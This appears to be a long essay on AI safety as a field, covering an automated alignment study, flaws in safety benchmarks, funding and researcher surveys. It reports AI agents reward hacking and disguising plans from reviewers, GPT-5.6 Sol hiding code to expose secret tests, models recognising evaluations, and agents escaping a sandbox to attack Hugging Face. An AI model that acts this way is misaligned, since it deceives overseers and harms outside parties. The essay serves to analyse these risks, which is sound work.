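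*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods to reduce ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts, privacy violations and power seeking. For each fault, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

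The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero.

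To limit the alignment tax, the study disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A loss counted only if the margins of error for the new and old models did not overlap, so small losses could pass. The paper therefore says that the methods "largely" preserved general abilities. Anthropic left that qualification out of its own summary, which says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

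The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also did better than the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

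Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150. The study is better evidence of the value of trying many things cheaply than of who has better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher $150. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both reduced the fault and passed the check on general abilities, which suggests that avoiding the alignment tax takes trial and error.

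In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by the study's measure. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Even a company that cared little about safety would want this method, because it could achieve most of the result with a fraction of the work.

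The study also supports Christiano's claim that later safety research would build on RLHF. On power seeking, 95 per cent of the agents' methods involved training on preferences between answers, mostly with DPO.

The agents sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. This was also one of the ten faults they were supposed to fix in other models. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, or it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the flagged attempts, and a model may overlook the kinds of tricks it would use itself, so 2.4 per cent is best read as a minimum.

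### Safety work that nobody is waiting to buy

Customers can notice most of the ten faults, as they could the ones RLHF fixed in 2022. Invented facts spoil a report, and a system that obeys instructions hidden in an email can leak the customer's data. Developers would pay to fix these faults even if nobody had ever worried about AI escaping human control.

Other safety work has no such customer. Chen and colleagues point out that rare or new failures often have no benchmark, so their agents would have no score to improve. Such a failure might be harmless in today's models but dangerous in stronger ones. A company that looks for it now pays for research that may benefit someone else or no one. Some faults may show up only after a system has worked on its own for days, so each experiment takes days too. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than general ability in such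 cases, because feedback on ability is easier to get.

Scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot judge for themselves, is also hard to sell. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to have AI systems study this problem. Companies have some reason to want a solution, since they gain little by automating research if they cannot tell good research from bad. But the sycophancy experiments suggest that people may be satisfied with help that is bad for them, in which case they have no reason to pay for better supervision.

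Monitoring is worth the money when cheating hurts whoever is running the system. Anthropic needed to catch its agents resubmitting old models, because otherwise it would have paid for worthless methods. An owner has much less reason to pay for a monitor if the agent gets him what he wants by harming a stranger.

Holding back a finished model is even harder to present as a benefit. OpenAI's test users liked the GPT-4o update, and the case for delaying it rested on a few testers' sense that something was off. Those testers needed the authority to stop the release, which a cheaper training method would not have given them.

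## Whether safety can be measured in a way that settles disputes

The testers who thought that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no score to back them up, and OpenAI released it. In 2012 the people who believed in neural networks did have a score, and their opponents found it hard to dismiss. Five things made AlexNet's result on ImageNet persuasive:

1. People agreed on the labels. Hardly anyone would dispute that a photograph showed a whippet.
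2. Entrants could not see the test answers. Russakovsky and colleagues released the 2010 answers after that year's contest but kept later ones secret.
3. The result was a single number, and other reasonable ways of scoring put the entries in the same order.
4. Other laboratories could train similar networks and get similar results.
5. AlexNet had no means of recognising a test. It turned pixels into labels in the same way wherever the pixels came from.

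Hendrycks and Woodside hoped that good metrics would do as much for safety. Safety researchers have since produced hundreds of benchmarks, but these have problems on all five points.

### Labels, secrecy and repeatable results

Some safety questions, such as whether an AI system deleted a file, have answers as definite as ImageNet's. But whether a chatbot should explain how a poison works depends on who is asking and why. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, makes a similar point about chemistry, where the ability that helps a student can also help someone do harm. People who weigh that benefit and risk differently will disagree about the right answer to a test question, and more testing won't settle their disagreement.

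Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

All 56 benchmarks were public, because Desai and colleagues left out any whose questions they could not obtain. Anyone can repeat a test when its questions are public, but a developer can also train on those questions, deliberately or by accident.

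Repeating a test does not guarantee the same result either. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study. The rankings mostly agreed on ten benchmarks but hardly agreed on four others, probably because the two studies presented the questions differently. Tests that ask a model to classify photographs don't have this problem, because a photograph doesn't need to be worded. The comparison is rough, since the two studies had only three models in common.

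### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score is not much use if it mainly measures how capable a model is. Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which a company can easily do if bigger models automatically get better safety scores.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put all the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another:

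capability score = w₁z₁ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here the z's are a model's rescaled test results and the w's are the weights. This one number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among the models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

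ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/[n(n² − 1)]

The number of models is n, and dᵢ is the gap between model i's two ranks. Suppose five models rank the same on safety as on capability, except that the top two have swapped places and so have the bottom two. The squared gaps add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. Exactly opposite rankings would give −100 per cent.

The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

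| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
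| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. The weapons benchmark tracks capability just as closely but in the opposite direction, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. A company therefore could not use it to present a bigger model as a safer one.

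Sometimes the choice of formula determines how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, while another is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they get different Brier scores. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that leaves out the part due to accuracy had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

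A benchmark can still measure safety when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers about medicines, people who rely on those answers are safer. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models grow, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that growth won't fix. Their findings are therefore more useful for deciding who deserves credit for an improvement than for judging whether a system is safe.

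Researchers can also avoid the confusion by testing a safety method on one fixed model and measuring the model's general abilities before and after, as Chen and colleagues did with their automated researchers. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last as a norm. Early researchers on image corruption had measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. Conference reviewers could enforce the norm for papers, but not for a company's announcement of a new model.

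The problem persists in newer models. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, both for models from before October 2024 and for later ones. One of the bias benchmarks, BBQ, asks questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked results on reasoning tests more closely than results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure companies report for a new model.

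### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Unlike ImageNet's alternative scores, safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often rank models differently. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks that both measured bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content often had a correlation near zero, or even a negative one. The scoring method could matter more than the subject being tested. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree even when they tested different things.

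Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated faults. If it does, a company can't support a general claim about bias with one score, and a critic can usually find another benchmark on which the same model does badly.

Safety benchmarks also give conflicting results for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell harmless records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in what it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm but second to last on InjecAgent. On R-Judge it recognised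 only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that attempts a harmful task but completes none of it scores as well as one that refuses.

R-Judge's official score has a stranger flaw. The score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

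F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and, because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. By contrast, a program that made the same five guesses for every ImageNet photograph would have been wrong 99.5 per cent of the time.

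Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. Their early results show how easily a small comparison misleads. With seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm seemed to do badly at recognising harmless records (ρ = −0.64), but the pattern disappeared when there were 18 models (ρ = 0.02).

### Systems that recognise or cheat the test

The artificial scenarios used to test language models often contain signs that they are tests. When a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. They measured it from the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed any awareness that the model did not write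 down.

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it as elsewhere. But if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it will get an excellent safety score that is useless for predicting how it treats customers.

A model can also undermine a score by cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI systems, found this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

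The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide but usable range of 75 to 350 minutes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the new result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you are in boots.

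METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. And the time horizon measures ability, which is easier to define than safety.

METR did not test the model's alignment in the same depth, but it found the cheating it saw somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and reported it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling error rate on ImageNet meant that programs were getting better at recognising pictures, but a falling rate of detected misbehaviour could mean that models are getting either safer or better at hiding what they do. METR thinks that evaluators cannot tell which is happening from outside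 tests before release, and that they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

### From a test score to real use

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses ideas from psychological testing to work out which conclusions a benchmark score can support. A score justifies a wider conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. Anyone drawing such a conclusion should state those assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is weak.

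Suppose a chatbot refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests in a test, and its developer concludes that it is safe to release. Applied to this case, their conditions would require the developer to show that:

- the chatbot did not train on the test questions, and there were enough of them, fairly chosen;
- the result holds for other wordings and other ways of scoring;
- the requests cover the dangers that matter, and refusing them actually prevents harm;
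- the benefits of release justify the remaining failures, and no group of people bears an unfair share of the harm.

Evaluation awareness adds another condition, which is that the chatbot behaves the same way outside the test.

ImageNet would not pass a test this strict. Its rankings carried over to other pictures, but its exact scores did not. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that programs did 11 to 14 per cent worse on new pictures that researchers collected by the original procedure, and that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures could plausibly have more than one label.

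A ranking was enough in 2012, when the dispute was about whether neural networks were better than the older methods. It is also enough for researchers who want to know which of two safety methods works better. But a company deciding whether to release a system needs to know how often the system will fail and how much damage it will do, because even the safest model in a ranking can be too dangerous to release.

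Yu and colleagues suggest a rough way to get closer to real use. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95.1 per cent of hateful requests and 80.6 per cent of those involving violence or extremism. In a collection of real conversations, hateful requests made up 0.14 per cent of queries and violent ones 0.79 per cent. By this formula, about 70 hateful requests and 1,500 violent ones would get through per million queries. The paper prints about 11,500 for violence, which does not follow from its formula. The model failed to refuse violent requests about four times as often as hateful ones, but because violent requests are also more common, more than twenty times as many would get through.

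Even this treats every failure as equally bad. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between degrees of harm, and 81 per cent test only for dangers their designers already knew about.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand clean tests, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day would fail about 3,000 times daily.

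### Safety cases and outside audits

Developers could offer a safety case instead of a score. This is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to write them. Several groups of researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI since 2024, and OpenAI has proposed requiring them. A developer might argue, for example, that its model lacks the skill to help build a weapon, or that monitoring would stop the model before it did serious damage.

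Such an argument can draw on test results, records of real use and knowledge of how the company trained the model. It also has to state its assumptions, much as Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend. They compare the steps from a score to a conclusion to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of a single step may undermine the conclusion. Stating the assumptions lets critics focus on the weakest step.

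But the developer writes the safety case and has a strong incentive to make it sound convincing. Two experts who disagree about a weak step have no agreed way to settle their disagreement. Much of the evidence would also come from the tests already described and have the same problems.

Independent auditors would reduce the conflict of interest. When METR, an outside evaluator, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. Other researchers don't have this access, so they can't repeat the evaluation as they could repeat AlexNet's results. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. According to METR, the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR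 warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An auditor with a legal right to publish would be more convincing, although most people would still have to take its word.

An audit is unlikely to persuade sceptics the way AlexNet did. AlexNet only had to show that neural networks could do something, so one success that other people could check was enough. A developer who says that a system is safe is claiming that something will not happen. Successful tests cannot prove that claim, however many there are, because a single later failure would refute it.

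Evidence of danger is therefore more likely to persuade doubters than evidence of safety. A researcher who thinks worries about cheating are far-fetched can read what GPT-5.6 Sol did and look for similar behaviour in any model on the market. After *Gender Shades* showed that companies' products failed, those companies improved them.

The nearest equivalent for safety claims might be an open challenge. If a developer says that nobody can get instructions for a nerve agent out of its model, it could ask its best-known critics to set the rules, as Malik in effect did for neural networks, and pay anyone who succeeds. A year without a winner would be harder to dismiss than a test the company had designed and marked itself, though it would not prove the claim.

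## Whether safety now has the people, money and authority to change the field

Outsiders can hold an open challenge on an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. Good tests will therefore achieve little unless safety researchers also have enough people, steady funding and some way to make developers act on the results. Safety research has far more people and money than neural network research had in 2004. Its authority is harder to judge, and the best evidence comes from 2026, when accidents led companies to interrupt their own work.

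### People and papers

Hinton's CIFAR network began with about a dozen well-known members, and its first summer school had 28 participants. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

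These numbers are rough. The post's figure for each of about 120 organisations is an intuitive guess based on the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The figure for Google DeepMind is 30 people, but one reader thought the company's safety team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that each new edition had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. Even with 2,200 people, the whole field would be smaller than OpenAI, which had about 3,000 employees at the time.

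The post puts growth in technical safety staff at 21 per cent a year, which led a third reader to worry that safety was growing more slowly than the rest of AI. That figure understates growth, because the model behind it assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which inflates the early numbers. Going from 300 technical researchers to 600 in three years works out at 26 per cent a year, though the later list also includes some organisations that the earlier one missed.

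The number of published safety papers has grown much faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 and classify each as AI safety, reliability and explanation, fairness, or general capabilities. Safety rose from nine papers (0.3 per cent) in 2019 to 999 (8.3 per cent) in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

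Older counts give lower shares because they cover more of AI and use other definitions. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety made up 2 per cent of all AI research, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The Observatory had to write its own definition because no standard one existed, as it explains in *How we define AI safety tools*. By that definition, Carnegie Mellon University contributed to 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, according to the Observatory's *AI safety* page, followed by two Chinese institutions, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

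Most of the new conference papers come from outside the safety community. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, although the search probably missed about a tenth of such links. Similarly, after AlexNet, most of the teams that entered ImageNet with neural networks had no connection with Hinton's laboratory.

Machine learning researchers new to safety seem to prefer the parts of it that most resemble what they already do. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and another 457 are about alignment training. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, meaning ways to keep a misbehaving system from doing damage. The count leaves out workshops, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their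 work, so scheming, deception and control are less neglected than these figures suggest.

A share of 8.3 per cent also means something different for safety than for a method such as deep learning, which changed how people did research on vision, speech and translation. Researchers writing the other eleven papers in twelve can still ignore safety, and reviewers will rarely object.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. Some of the grants run for several years, so grantees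 will spend less than these amounts in any one year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated 1 November) lists 13 funders. Its figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 comes from public grant lists and includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Its figures for all 13 add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The sum counts some money twice, since funders give to one another. It also includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants in this area and whose programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

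In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, seventy times what CIFAR spent on Hinton's network in ten years. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies hired deep learning researchers away from universities after 2012, and Coefficient Giving is now encouraging people to leave the leading AI companies and start safety organisations.

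The new funders are less patient than CIFAR was. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on safety. It also promised more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, for two years. It thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. If so, a ten-year programme might finish too late. But fast, large grants suit people who already know what they want to do, whereas Hinton's group had to change course.

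More than half of the expected $1.85 billion comes from one organisation, so if its staff dislike an approach, the people working on that approach may have trouble finding another funder. The organisation appears under its old name in the acknowledgments of 120 of the safety papers in the conference count, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, is an alternative, but Moskovitz also provided nearly half of its main round in 2026.

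Governments have mostly given less, apart from the $300 million that LawZero received from Canada and Germany. Britain's Alignment Project has over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA has much less leverage through these awards than it had over speech researchers in the 1980s, because a safety laboratory with a Coefficient Giving grant can turn them down.

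The companies do not publish comparable safety budgets. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to the website Mentat, her tally was 3.4 per cent of staff at four companies, but the number of safety staff ranged from two or three at xAI to roughly 200 at OpenAI. Mentat also notes that nobody defined a "safety role", which could mean alignment research, content moderation or policy work.

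Companies also support outside research, but they set the terms. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023. Manifund reports no new grants from the fund in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

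### What machine learning researchers say about safety

Surveys suggest that machine-learning researchers have been sympathetic to safety for years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Sixty-eight per cent wanted the field to give safety more priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. The question defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and few engineers would oppose those goals.

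The same year, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted nine safety papers between them. That count uses a narrower definition, but the contrast is still striking. Researchers can sincerely want their field to do more about a problem while expecting someone else to do it. And vision researchers took up neural networks soon after disapproving of them, so approval seems to be a poor guide to what researchers will work on.

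The project AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a further round in 2024. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average was 18 per cent.

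Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited took part in the 2024 survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but worried people within each group could still have replied more often. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that money from backers of effective altruism who have campaigned on extinction risk may have influenced AI Impacts' questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask about the subject.

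*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This is a basic idea in the literature on AI risk, so many researchers who say they are concerned have apparently read little of that literature.

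More recent surveys cover slowing AI down, which would require researchers to give something up. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half want to slow or stop development. Both figures may come from the same survey, with the higher one including people who want a complete halt. A sample of about a hundred is too small to show whether opinion has moved since the summer.

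### The pioneers on different sides

Frickel and Gross expect a movement to form more easily when people of high standing are unhappy with their field. Safety meets that condition better than neural networks did. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Hinton is one of its senior advisers. Bengio also sits on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to the consensus, along with officials and representatives of civil society.

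The side a researcher took in the old dispute over neural networks does not predict their view of AI safety now. The report's senior advisers include Bernhard Schölkopf, who is known for his work on support vector machines, and Stuart Russell, whose textbook favoured probabilistic methods. LeCun worked on neural networks alongside Hinton and Bengio when the approach was out of favour, and shared the Turing Award with them, but he disagrees with both about the dangers of AI. He told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were ridiculous. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

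LeCun's remark about language models applies to only one design. If he is right, the most serious dangers may be further away than Hinton and Bengio fear, which would give safety researchers more time. Some other design could still reach human-level intelligence and be dangerous, and LeCun has long worked on alternatives. His view of language models is therefore a better reason for calm about the next few years than about AI in general.

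Hinton and Bengio have probably helped AI safety most by making it a respectable subject for governments and young researchers. Their eminence cannot settle the debate, because LeCun, another eminent founder of deep learning, disagrees with them. Reputation still influences the debate more than it should, because nobody can yet run a test like ImageNet on systems more capable than people.

Some current and former employees of AI companies are also warning publicly about the danger. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Palisade Research, a non-profit, then released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google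 DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He said he stays because he believes his work reduces the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses

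In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

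In Fligstein and McAdam's theory, a shock usually reaches a field from a neighbouring one. This shock came from the field's best-known company, and outsiders reacted to it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. Fifty-five per cent said slowing AI down would be good, and 13 per cent said it would be bad. Seventy-three per cent thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries.

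OpenAI's first response was short. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

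A second incident led to a broader pause. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that the company then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

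These pauses changed when the two companies trained their models, but may not have changed how they trained them. A company could add monitoring after an accident and drop it a year later to save time, and outsiders might never know.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised. In April 2025 OpenAI had given good user ratings more weight than a few testers' unease about GPT-4o, but this time it put poor safety test results ahead of the sales a new model would have brought.

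It is the clearest case so far of safety deciding a release, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had just been through two embarrassing incidents, and politicians and the public were watching. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, because it could delete a customer's files or break into somebody's network in the customer's name. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

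The accidents gave outside safety researchers a new role. METR and Redwood could investigate because, like the early bioethicists, they already had the expertise. But courts and government commissions called on the bioethicists, whereas OpenAI itself chose METR and Redwood and could decline to invite them next time.

### Promises, proposals and law

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a commitment in its safety policy to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that under the new version, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a pledge gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite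 it when it becomes a disadvantage.

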